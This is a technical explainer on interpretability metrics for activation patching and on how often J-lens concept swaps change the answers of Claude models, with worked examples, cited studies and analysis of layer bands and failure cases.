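The probability of the target answer is easy to interpret, but the same change in logits can move it by very different amounts. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the target trails by 1 logit, gaining 2 logits raises its probability from 27 to 73 percent. If the target trails by 6, the same gain raises its probability from 0.2 to only 1.8 percent. Heimersheim and Nanda's main objection to probability as a metric is that it magnifies effects near the point where the answer changes and shrinks them elsewhere.

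Taking the logarithm removes much of the distortion. From the softmax formula,

log p(w) = z(w) − log Σ exp(z(v))

so a gain in the logit of w passes straight through while w is still unlikely. Once w is the top token, log p(w) is close to its maximum of 0 and can hardly rise further, however much more confident the model becomes. The sum also involves every other token, so log p(w) can improve because w rose or because its rivals fell.

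In the difference between two log-probabilities, the sum cancels:

log p(target) − log p(original) = z(target) − z(original)

The logit difference is therefore the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The clean value of −5 in the example means that "8" is about 148 times as likely as "6".

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because it matches the way a transformer works. Apart from a normalisation step, each addition to the residual stream shifts the logit difference by a fixed amount, regardless of the other additions. An attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) that always adds 1 in favour of the right name scores 1 on every prompt, but its effect on probability would depend on how confident the model already was. The logit difference also stays the same when something raises both answers equally, as a component that favours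 numerals in general would do for "6" and "8" on the legs question.

The logit difference has a serious weakness, which Heimersheim and Nanda point out themselves. It can grow because the target rose or because the original answer fell, and anything that damages the model will probably lower the original answer, since that token starts with the highest logit. In swap B, for example, "6" gains 6 logits relative to "8" but only 1.5 relative to "the". The other 4.5 come from "8" falling relative to "the". In swap C, "6" gains 5.2 logits relative to "8", and 2.7 of that is also a gain relative to "the".

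The logit difference can rise even when an edit destroys the model's output completely. Suppose an edit gives every token the same logit, so that the model no longer distinguishes one word from another. The logit difference rises from −5 to 0, nearly the same gain as in swap C. Probability would correctly show a failure here if the vocabulary were realistically large. With 100,000 tokens, a uniform output would give "6" a probability of 0.001 percent, far below its clean value. In the four-token example, that probability would rise to 25 percent, so the damage would look like an improvement.

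One remedy is to compare the target with more than one rival. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* subtracts the mean logit of the nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the original level. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all the options. If the example uses the logit of "6" minus the mean logit of the other three tokens, the clean value is −2.7, and swaps A, B and C score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, which moves swap B from first place to last.

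Another remedy is to discard damaged runs. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat" and patched in activations from prompts with a different number or a different rule. They counted a flip between "dog" and "cat" only if the two words together held at least 30 percent of the probability. With this condition, a random vector of matching length produced flips only about 2 percent of the time. But the condition would not exclude swap B, where "6" and "8" together hold 38 percent and "6" is ahead. The trial would count as a flip to "6" even though the model outputs "the".

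### How much the metric can change a conclusion

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the findings of patching experiments depend on choices like these. They copied activations from a run on an original prompt into a run on an altered prompt and measured how far this restored the original answer. They compared probability, logit difference and KL divergence as metrics. They also compared two ways of altering the prompt, adding random noise to the key words and replacing them with similar words.

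For factual recall, they used 145 pairs of prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, on GPT-2 XL. They patched the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at every token of the prompt. The question was where the model looks up the fact. An influential earlier answer, from Meng and colleagues, was the last token of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at that token and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens of the name:

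| How the prompt was altered | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Similar words | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With similar words, both metrics show a larger effect at the last token than at the middle tokens, but the difference is much greater for probability. With noise, probability still clearly supports the last-token account, but logit difference shows a larger effect at the middle tokens.

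Their other main experiment concerned components that make the right answer less likely. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small answers "Mary". Earlier researchers had found two attention heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and head), that lower the logit of the correct name. Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", patched one head at a time over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10, whose effect of −0.022 fell short of the −0.027 cutoff.

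This happens because a probability cannot fall below zero. In the altered run, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, but logit difference could still detect them.

The same floor affects swaps. Before a swap, the target answer usually has a probability close to zero because the clean run favours a different answer. If the swap makes the target even less likely, its probability hardly changes, and the edit appears to have had no effect. The logit difference would show that the edit moved the model away from the target answer, which is a failure that needs a different explanation.

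Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference in general and advise against probability. Additivity makes logit differences attractive, but they found that patching several neighbouring layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. Single-layer results therefore cannot fully predict the effect of a swap across a band.

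### Normalised effect and KL divergence

A gain of 5 logits means more on a prompt where the answers are 5 apart than on one where they are 20 apart. To put prompts on a common scale, researchers divide the change by the largest change they could reasonably expect:

normalised effect = (LD(swapped) − LD(clean)) / (LD(reference) − LD(clean))

LD is the logit difference, and the reference is a run in which the model gives the target answer without a swap, for instance on "The number of legs on an ant is". The table assumes that the logit for "6" is 5 higher than the logit for "8" in that run. A score of 0 means the swap did not change the logit difference, and a score of 1 means it changed it as much as naming the other animal in the prompt would.

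Normalising does not correct for damage. The edit that makes all logits equal scores exactly 0.5 here, about the same as swaps A and C. A normalised effect of 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that a swap half succeeded, unless the researcher has also checked the individual logits.

Small denominators cause another problem, because a tiny change becomes a huge score when the clean and reference runs hardly differ. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) removes such pairs, which left 229 of 256 pairs in one task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead averages the numerators and denominators separately and then divides. For example, if one trial gains 1 out of a possible 10 and another gains 1 out of a possible 0.5, the average of the two ratios is 1.05, which looks like complete success, but the ratio of the averages is 0.19.

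Scores above 1 are possible, especially at double strength, and it isn't obvious whether they are good. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, faced this question when scoring circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that should reproduce its behaviour on a task. Their basic score has the same form as the normalised effect: 0 is the logit difference with every component removed, and 1 is that of the whole model. A circuit that leaves out the components working against the right answer can exceed 1. They therefore compute two totals over circuits of different sizes:

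CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the score of a circuit that contains a fraction k of the model's connections. CPR (circuit performance ratio) rewards high scores without limit, while CMD (circuit–model distance) treats a score of 1.2 as being as wrong as a score of 0.8. For a swap, CMD's approach makes more sense when the claim is that ant has taken over spider's role, because a real replacement should have about the same effect as a real ant prompt. Cutting scores off at 1 would hide the overshoot, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a patching study of how models read bar charts, leaves its scores uncut.

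KL divergence compares the whole output distribution instead of two tokens:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w))

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With the clean run as P and the swapped run as Q, it measures how much the swap changed the output, regardless of the direction of the change. Swap B has by far the highest value in the example. This version is therefore useful for checking side effects but not for measuring success. Zhang and Nanda instead measure how close the patched run comes to the run that supplied the activation. For a swap, this would mean measuring the distance from the ant prompt's output, with lower values being better. Even then, the score would include the effects of differences in wording between the two prompts that have nothing to do with legs.

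### Answers with several spellings or several tokens

All these metrics treat the target answer as a single token, but "6", "six", "Six" and the same strings with a space in front can all be separate tokens. Suppose the target is six, and after a swap the model gives "8" a probability of 40 percent, "6" 30 percent and "six" 25 percent. The trial counts as a failure because "8" is the top token, even though the two tokens for six have a combined probability of 55 percent.

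The simplest solution is to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable forms. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does this for idioms, with one set of tokens for the figurative reading and another for the literal one, and measures how an intervention changes each total. For a logit-based metric, the combined logit is log Σ exp(z), where z is the logit of each form. The researcher should combine the forms of the original answer in the same way as those of the target, or the comparison will be biased towards whichever answer has more forms on its list. The researcher should also choose both lists before looking at the outputs.

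Longer answers raise a harder problem. If a model has one token per digit, "146" and "148" begin with the same two tokens, and a metric based on the first token cannot tell them apart. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores the complete answer instead:

S(a) = Σ log P(a_t | prompt, a_1, …, a_(t−1))

The researcher feeds in the answer one token at a time and adds up the log-probability of each token given the ones before it. The difference between the target answer's total and the original answer's total replaces the logit difference. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also includes the end-of-text token in the total. Without it, "14" would get full credit even if the model was going to write "146".

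Each additional token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so longer answers start at a disadvantage. Measuring the change from the clean run removes most of this disadvantage, because the two answers differ in length by the same amount in both runs. Researchers also can't rank a longer answer by its total, because they can't score every possible string. To apply the top-1 test to a longer answer, they have to let the model write out its answer and compare the text with the expected one.

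### Interchange intervention accuracy

The interchange interventions of Geiger and colleagues have their own success measure, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The predicted output comes from a causal model, which is a small explicit diagram of the steps that the researcher thinks the network follows, such as finding the animal and then its number of legs. In simplified form, the definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) is

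IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network's output after the intervention = causal model's output after the same intervention]

A network can answer every input correctly without fully following the steps of a proposed causal model. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. The proposed causal model has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 possible interventions. The network's output differs from the causal model's on 6 of them, which gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 26/32, or 81.25 percent.

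The swap success rate is IIA measured only on trials where the answer should change. Setting the animal to ant in the diagram gives "6", so the swap succeeds if the network also gives "6". IIA can also include trials where the diagram predicts no change, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues test whether methods can isolate a city's country, continent or language inside a model. In half of their trials, the question is about the attribute that the intervention changes, so the answer should change. In the other half, the question is about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 percent on this test, but zero in a swap experiment where every answer should change. Copying the city's whole vector, which changes every attribute at once, averaged 45 to 53 percent across layers.

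The unchanged trials are useful because they test whether an edit is specific. A swap can have a high success rate on the legs question and also alter answers that have nothing to do with the animal. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of trial would show both how often the swap changes the answers it should and how often it leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

Trained directions can also inflate IIA. Distributed alignment search, the strongest method in the benchmark's first round, adjusts its directions until interventions along them give the outputs that the causal model predicts. Thavarasa and Sukumar used a version of it to look for the part of a model that chooses between "dog" and "cat". The IIA was 1.00 on new items with the same two words, but when they applied the same directions to a different pair, the success rate was about zero in all three of their models. The directions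 were specific to the original words, and the perfect IIA did not show this. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, credits substantial improvements to newer methods with non-linear components. These methods are more flexible, so tests on new answers are more important.

J-lens swaps are less prone to this problem because the procedure doesn't fit the vectors to the test answers. Researchers still choose the swap strength and the layer band, but those settings can't be fitted to the answers nearly as closely as thousands of trainable numbers can.

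### When to count successes and when to measure logits

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploring a model and confirming a hypothesis about it. For exploration, they advise against metrics that depend on crossing a threshold, including accuracy, top-k success and rank. Suppose that changing "8" to "6" requires closing a gap of 5 logits, and that five layers can each contribute 1.2. Swapping any one of them alone leaves "8" on top, so the success count is zero for every layer, as if none of them mattered. If four layers are already part of the swap, adding the fifth closes the remaining gap of 0.2, and that layer seems responsible for the whole change. The logit difference would show a contribution of 1.2 from each layer.

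A scan over layers or token positions is exploration in this sense, so it should use the logit difference or a log-probability. Gurnee and colleagues do this when they compare how deep in the model swaps of an intermediate concept and swaps of the answer take effect. Researchers should report both answers' logits alongside the difference, so that readers can see whether the target's logit rose or the original's fell.

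The spider swap is a confirmatory test because the hypothesis specifies the exact output in advance. Heimersheim and Nanda accept discrete metrics for confirmation, since what matters is whether the model gets the answer right. Top-1 success also requires the target to beat every other token in the vocabulary, while the logit difference compares it only with "8", so damage to the model is less likely to count as success.

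The drawback of this safeguard is that it sharply separates similar cases. Swap A fails by 0.1 logits and swap C succeeds by 0.2. That difference decides the answer if the model always outputs its top token. If the model samples from its probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it would answer "6" in about 38 percent of attempts after either swap.

The success rate also depends on how confident the model was before the swap. Suppose a swap shifts the logit difference between "8" and "6" by 5 in favor of "6" in two models. In the first model's clean run, "8" leads by 4, so the swap succeeds. In the second's, "8" leads by 8, so the swap fails, even though the concept has the same influence in both models. A comparison of success rates between models, or between kinds of question, can therefore reflect differences in confidence as much as differences in how the models use the concept. Reporting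 the logit differences before and after each swap would separate the two explanations and require almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the logits.

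## How often do swaps work on Claude models?

J-lens swaps on Claude succeed between 0 and almost 90 percent of the time, depending on the task and the concept. Gurnee and colleagues ran three main experiments, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless they specify another model. When the model has picked an item, such as a sport, a swap brings a different item into its top five outputs in 88 percent of trials. Swapping the unstated middle step of a two-hop prompt makes the target answer the top output in 54 to 70 percent of trials. When the prompt names a concept and asks something about it, a swap at normal strength succeeds in 40 percent of trials.

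### Naming an item the model has picked

In the simplest task, the model thinks of an item from one of fourteen categories, including sports, languages, countries and animals, and then names it in one word. The J-lens shows the choice before the model outputs it. For example, "Soccer" is strong in a late layer at the colon just before the answer, and the model then answers "Soccer". Gurnee and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers per category, once by J-lens score and once by next-token logit. The two rankings were usually similar, and more so in later layers.

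For each swap, they drew a random target from the same category, excluding the model's ten most likely outputs, and edited every token position. The target reached the top five in 88 percent of trials. They don't report the number of trials.

Anthropic's summary cites the change from soccer to rugby as evidence that the J-lens reading does not just record a choice made elsewhere. But this is the easiest of the three tests for a J-lens vector to pass. The rugby vector already pushes the model towards the word "rugby", and the task requires only that word. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship between the lens and the model's reports follows from how they built the lens. A harder test is whether the model can use the new concept to work something out, such as how many players are on a rugby team.

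### Answering through an unstated step

Gurnee and colleagues tested swaps on 50 two-hop factual prompts like the spider question, each with a known, single-token intermediate concept. They replaced the intermediate with a target concept chosen at random from the same category, and counted a success only if the target's answer became the top output. Swaps succeeded on 27 of the 50 prompts (54 percent) for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 35 (70 percent) for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

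These successes are harder to dismiss than those in the naming task, because the model has to output a different word from the one swapped in. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself. This is evidence against the possibility that the ant vector contains some of the direction for "6" and the swap therefore inserts the answer directly.

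A swap may fail on these prompts because it didn't replace the concept, or because the model picked up the new concept but lacks the fact needed to answer. For example, the model might give the wrong number of legs for a randomly chosen animal even when the prompt names it. The model could also have answered the original question incorrectly, in which case there may have been no "spider" step to redirect. Gurnee and colleagues don't describe checking for missing facts or wrong original answers. Haiku is the smallest of the three models and has probably learned the fewest facts, so its lower success rate could reflect missing facts as well as a difference in how it uses the J-lens directions. The gap in success is also only eight prompts, which is small for a set of 50.

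The success rate also depends on the choice of prompts. In a separate experiment with 90 two-hop prompts, the ordinary J-lens swap succeeded on 60 percent. Both sets test the same ability with the same top-1 cutoff, so "about two thirds" describes the two-hop result more fairly than 70 percent.

The intermediate step can also be a decision rather than a fact. In one example, the prompt gives a history of choices between A and B that ends in A, states that the last outcome made the model happy or sad, and asks it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. With "happy", words such as "repeat" appear in the J-lens and the model answers "A". With "sad", words such as "switch" appear and it answers "B". Swapping the two groups of words changed the answer in both directions. With only two plausible answers, an edit could turn A into B just by damaging the model's preference for A. That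 explanation is less likely here because the swap also turned B into A.

### One swap, sixteen questions

The third experiment tests whether different computations all read the same J-lens direction. Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts that each require a different fact about a named concept, such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They then swapped France for China with the same edit in every prompt, and the model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's summary adds a question about currency, which the model answered with "Yuan". If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, this edit should have changed at most one of these answers.

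The full experiment covers four categories: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category has four concepts and four questions, which Gurnee and colleagues call functions. The four concepts make 12 ordered pairs, since swapping France to China and swapping China to France are separate trials. Testing 12 pairs on each of the 16 functions gives 192 trials, or 48 per category.

The target answer became the top output in 76 trials, or 40 percent. The categories contributed very unequally:

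| Category | Successes at normal strength | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42 | 48 | 88% |
| Months and animals together | 34 | 96 | 35% |
| Number words | 0 | 48 | 0% |
| All | 76 | 192 | 40% |

Excluding countries, the swaps involved months and animals, and 34 of 144 succeeded, or 24 percent. Gurnee and colleagues describe the month swaps as partly successful and the animal swaps as rarely successful, so months must account for at least 18 of the 34 successes.

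The overall figure of 40 percent therefore describes none of the categories well, because it averages one category where swaps nearly always work, one where they never do, and two in between. The France example comes from the category with the best results, so a reader who saw only that example would expect swaps to work much more often than they did in the experiment.

### What the failures look like

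Gurnee and colleagues publish the outcome of every trial in 4×4 grids, one for each function. The rows are the concepts named in the prompt, and the columns are the concepts swapped in. Each cell shows the model's top output after the swap. If the target answer isn't first, a small number gives its rank. The diagonal cells, where the two concepts are the same, show the model's answer without any swap.

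In the country grids, six of the 48 swaps failed. The grids are therefore close to the pattern that would appear if every swap worked, where all cells in a column contain the same answer because only the swapped-in concept matters. If no swap worked, only the prompt would matter, and all cells in a row would contain the same answer.

The diagonal also shows whether the model can answer the question for each target concept, because every target appears there in an unedited prompt with the same question. If the model answers that prompt correctly, a failed swap to that concept can't be due to a missing fact. The two-hop experiment leaves that explanation open.

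In most failures, the top output is still the correct answer for the original concept. Few trials lose the original answer without gaining the target, so the flip rate in this experiment must be fairly close to the swap success rate. Most failed edits have too little effect, and edits rarely damage the model enough to produce an unrelated answer.

When a swap fails, the target answer often still appears lower down the list. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the edit moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough. The ranks alone are weak evidence for this, because the grids show the target's rank only after the swap. If the answer to a question is a month, the other months are likely to rank near the top even without a swap, so a target in fifth place may have been there all along. Gurnee and colleagues also measure how far each swap shifts the output towards the target,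 which is a better guide to partial success than the final rank.

They describe the failures in words and give no median rank. The *jacobian-lens* documentation lists the released data as prompt sets for repeating the experiments and mentions no trial results. Anyone who wants the answer ranks before and after each swap would have to run the prompts on an open-weights model.

### What doubling the strength adds

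Doubling the swap strength tests more directly whether the edits were too small. At α = 2, successes rise from 76 to 101 of 192 (53 percent), so at least 25 of the 116 failures at normal strength became successes. The number of failures that became successes is higher than 25 if any of the original successes failed at double strength, which is possible because a strong edit can overshoot.

Most of the improvement came from categories other than countries. Countries had only six failures left, so they can account for at most six of the 25 additional successes. The other three categories must have gained at least 19, raising their combined total from 34 to at least 53 of 144, or 37 percent.

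Gurnee and colleagues' explanation that the swap was too weak thus accounts for a meaningful share of the failures. But 91 trials, nearly half of the total, still failed at double strength. Either these trials needed an even stronger swap, or the J-lens vectors for those concepts don't match what the model uses to answer.

### Workspace loading

To measure how strongly a source concept is present before a swap, Gurnee and colleagues use a quantity they call workspace loading (the "workspace" is their name for the shared set of representations they believe the J-lens reveals). It is the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the source concept's J-lens vector in the clean run:

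loading = average of (h · v_s) / (|h| |v_s|)

The average covers the concept's token positions in the prompt and the position where the model produces its answer. Values near 1 don't occur in practice, because the 25 or so J-lens vectors active at a token together account for no more than a tenth of the activation's variance.

Countries have the highest loading and swap most reliably, while number words have the lowest and swap worst. Gurnee and colleagues report that loading predicts swap success well. Because loading comes from the clean run, a researcher can calculate it before attempting any swap and identify which concepts' swaps are likely to fail.

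It is less clear why loading predicts success. One possibility is that a high loading shows that the model relies on the J-lens direction. Another is that a high loading simply makes the edit larger, as the swap formula implies. The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose that the source and target vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and that the target is absent from the activation. The length of the edit relative to the activation is then

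|h′ − h| / |h| = √2 × α × loading

If a concept has a hypothetical loading of 0.10, a swap at normal strength moves the activation by 14 percent of its length. If the loading is 0.02, the swap moves it by less than 3 percent, or less than 6 percent at double strength. Whatever the actual loadings, a concept with a fifth of another's loading needs five times the strength (α) to receive an equally large edit. Comparing the two at the same α therefore puts the concept with the lower loading at a disadvantage.

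Rescaling every edit to the same length would distinguish the two possibilities. If swaps of number words still failed, low loading would indicate that the model doesn't use those directions for the task. If the swaps began to succeed, the size of the edits would explain much of the difference between categories.

The relationship is also based on only sixteen source concepts across the 192 trials, four from each category, and the categories differ in many ways besides loading. For example, country names are proper nouns with many associated facts, while number words appear in almost every kind of text. The difference between countries and numbers could create a strong overall trend even if loading made no difference within a category. Comparing strongly loaded countries with weakly loaded ones would be a better test.

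### Why number words fail

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the 0 of 48 result on numbers. The model may compute with small integers in a part of its activations that the J-lens doesn't capture. Or it may use a shared representation of small integers whose directions don't line up with the J-lens vectors for the number tokens. Better vectors would fix the swaps only if the second explanation is right.

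Number swaps work in some other tasks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of a line of text, the model answered "46". After they swapped the forties for the sixties, it answered "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The answers followed the swapped values reliably across eleven passages. However, the exact counterpart of 46 is 66, so an experiment that required the exact number would have scored the "65" trial as a failure.

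An arithmetic example gives more detail. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model first computes 21, then 42, then 49. Gurnee and colleagues swapped different numbers at every token position over the upper half of the layers:

| Concept replaced | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 21, the result of the addition | The answer implied by the new number becomes the top output |
| 42, the result of the multiplication | The answer implied by the new number becomes the top output |
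| "doubled", replaced with "tripled" | The answer changes to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7 |
| 7, the last number in the prompt | The implied answer becomes much more likely, but 49 stays on top |
| 17 or 4, the first numbers in the prompt | Almost none |

After the swaps for 21 and 42, the later steps correctly used the new number. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while replacing 42 with 63 made it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. The answers differed because different operations remained after each swap.

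Claude can therefore calculate with numbers that a J-lens swap inserts, at least when they replace a result it has computed. Swapping the numbers written in the prompt, 4 and 17, had no effect. The number words in the 192 trials are more like these, because the prompt also states them outright. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model adds 4 and 17 outside the part of the activation that the J-lens captures. But the swaps would also have no effect if the vectors for "4" and "17" missed the model's representation of those numbers.

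A swap could miss a concept that the model represents under a different word. In the analysis of this calculation, no J-lens vector for "2" appeared, but one for "doubled" did, apparently because the model had merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation. There would therefore have been little of the "2" vector to swap for "3". The same could be true of some number words in the 192 trials.

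Directions from another source could help decide between the explanations. For the intermediate results in the arithmetic prompt, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over many prompts in which a result had a given value. They then subtracted the average for the true value from the average for another value and added the difference to the activation, which changed the model's answer. Applying this method to the number-word prompts would show whether the numbers have usable directions that the J-lens vectors miss.

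### Why the three rates can't be compared directly

It is tempting to read 88, 70 and 40 percent as a scale on which swaps become less reliable as tasks get harder. The experiments differ in too many other ways for that:

| | Naming an item | Two-hop prompts | One swap, many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the concept | The model picks it | The model infers it from clues | The prompt names it |
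| Required output | The new concept | A fact about the new concept | A fact about the new concept |
| Choice of target | Random, same category, outside the top ten outputs | Random, same category | Each of the other three concepts in the category |
| Cutoff for success | Top five | Top one | Top one |
| Trials | Fourteen categories | 50 prompts per model | 192 |
| Result on Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 70% | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

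The cutoff alone could account for much of the difference. A top-1 cutoff could lower the 88 percent naming rate, and a top-five cutoff could raise the other two. The rate for the 192 trials could rise considerably, since failed swaps there often left the target answer somewhere below the top. The edits may also have differed in strength across the experiments. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled the different edits to the same size in the comparison that produced the naming rate, but they describe no rescaling in the other two experiments.

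The gap between 70 and 40 percent is more surprising, because the task with the lower rate has fewer steps. "The capital of France is" requires one fact, while the spider question requires two. Part of the reason may be that the one-step prompt names the concept. In a two-hop prompt, the model has to work out "spider" in its intermediate layers, where the swap can replace it. When the prompt already contains "France", the model may retrieve the fact by a route the swap doesn't affect. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could still recall simple facts after they removed its strongest J-lens contents, which shows that such a route exists. Swaps on country facts still worked in 42 of 48 trials, so naming the concept doesn't prevent a swap from working.

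Selection may also have raised the success rate on the two-hop prompts. Gurnee and colleagues say they confirmed that the intermediate concept appeared in the J-lens before swapping it. If they did this for all 50 prompts, they left out the kind of weakly loaded concept that caused most of the failures in the 192 trials.

The mix of categories can also change the overall rate substantially. If countries had made up half of the 192 trials and the other three categories had split the rest equally, the same category rates would have produced an overall rate of 56 percent instead of 40. A set of only countries would have produced 88 percent, coincidentally the same as the rate on the naming task.

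Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because most of the design stays fixed. The three Claude models were tested with the same type of prompt and the same cutoff, the four categories had equal numbers of trials, and the two swap strengths used the same 192 pairs. Success rates differed most between categories, with country facts and number words 88 percentage points apart. Moving from Haiku to Sonnet raised the success rate by 16 points, and doubling the swap strength raised it by 13.

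## How does success depend on the layers swapped?

On a two-hop prompt, a swap has to act after the model has inferred the unstated concept, such as "spider", and before later layers have finished using it to look up the answer. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-lens readings on Claude carry meaningful content between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth, but swaps at the two ends of that band test different things.

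Their layer numbers are percentages, so L38 is the layer 38 percent of the way through the model. They report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart. The band contains 14 of these layers, and the spacing means each edge could be off by a few points. In Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, the same percentages would fall at about layers 13 and 31, but Gemma's band may have different edges.

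### Locating the band

J-lens vectors change direction from layer to layer, so comparing "spider" at one layer with "spider" at another doesn't reveal much. Gurnee and colleagues instead compared how the words relate to each other. At each layer, they computed the similarity between every pair of J-lens vectors, which gives a large table. They then measured how well the tables from two layers match, using centred kernel alignment (CKA):

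CKA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| |L|)

K and L are the two tables after centring, which removes the row and column averages. ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |K| is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern, even if every vector has rotated between the layers.

The layers fell into three groups: roughly the first third, a long middle group and a short late group. Layers in the same group had similar tables. In some models the change between groups is more gradual, and sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

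Four other measures put the edges in about the same places:

| Measure | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy: how often one of the top J-lens tokens is the model's top output | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis: how far a few tokens' scores stand out from the rest | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Autocorrelation: how often the same token stays on top at nearby positions | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |
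| Effective dimension: the share of the residual stream's dimensions that the J-lens vectors spread across | Small | Much larger | Rises again, by less |

The excess kurtosis of token scores z, with mean m and standard deviation s, is the average of ((z − m)/s)⁴, minus 3. The fourth power gives most of the weight to extreme scores, and subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution. Random scores would produce a value near zero, while a high value means that a few words score far above all the others.

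Together, these measures suggest that J-lens readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, that in the middle layers they reflect concepts that persist across several tokens, and that in the last few layers they reflect the word the model is about to output. The upper edge of the middle band is less certain than the lower edge. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of the upper edge somewhat post hoc, and they have no principled definition that separates a concept in use from a word the model is preparing to output.

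The lower edge has a different problem, which they also acknowledge. All five measures come from the J-lens, so the measures would give the same results if the early layers contained concepts that the lens can't read. The averaged Jacobian links each layer to the end of the model, and early layers are the furthest from it.

### Checking the lower edge without the lens

To test whether something changes in the model itself at L38, Gurnee and colleagues gave it words that were a blend of two countries. A model represents each input token with a vector called an embedding. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with the mixture

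(1 − β)·e_B + β·e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of two countries and β runs from 0 to 1. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At every layer, they measured where the resulting activation h(β) lies on the line between the two unblended cases:

share = (h(β) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / |h(1) − h(0)|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with β, so an equal blend gave a roughly equal mix in the activation. From about L38, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of β. Even the most ambiguous blends usually produced middle-layer activations that matched one country or the other.

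This measurement doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence of a change near the lower edge. But the change is less sudden than a single number makes it look. A more detailed analysis separated the J-lens part of the activation from the rest and found that the switch sharpened steeply between about L21 and L42 in both parts. The measurement also covers only country names and provides no evidence about the upper edge.

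A smaller piece of evidence comes from the model's weights alone. Near the start of the band, MLP neurons' output directions align somewhat more with the next layer's attention weights than random directions do, but this effect disappears soon afterwards. Neither check rules out usable concepts in layers before L38.

### Why early swaps can fail

A J-lens swap in the first third of the model can fail because the vectors for the whole vocabulary are concentrated in a few dimensions there, so many words share nearly the same directions. Moving an activation from "spider" towards "ant" in these layers would also move it along the differences between many unrelated pairs of words.

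Other directions do work in early layers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, gave three open-weights models calendar questions of the form "Four months from May is". At each layer, they averaged the activations for each starting month and added the difference between two months' averages at the month's token. Throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for the new month. Doing the same for the interval ("four") also worked in these layers.

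They then built directions from the month the model was about to output and added them at the last token. These worked mainly in the last third of the layers. All the results measure shifts in logit preference between months, not how often the new answer would have beaten every other token in the vocabulary. But the results do show that early layers can respond strongly to an intervention, so when an early J-lens swap fails, the J-lens vectors may be the cause.

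The two-thirds mark also fits the country swaps on Gemma by Zahedi and colleagues, which stopped working at the country's token after layer 21 or 22 of 34, about 62 to 65 percent of the way through. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a similar change in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and in the other version Mary gives the bag. Copying the residual stream from one version to the other changes the answer when done at the giver's name in early layers or at the last token in later ones. The transition comes at layers 7 and 8.

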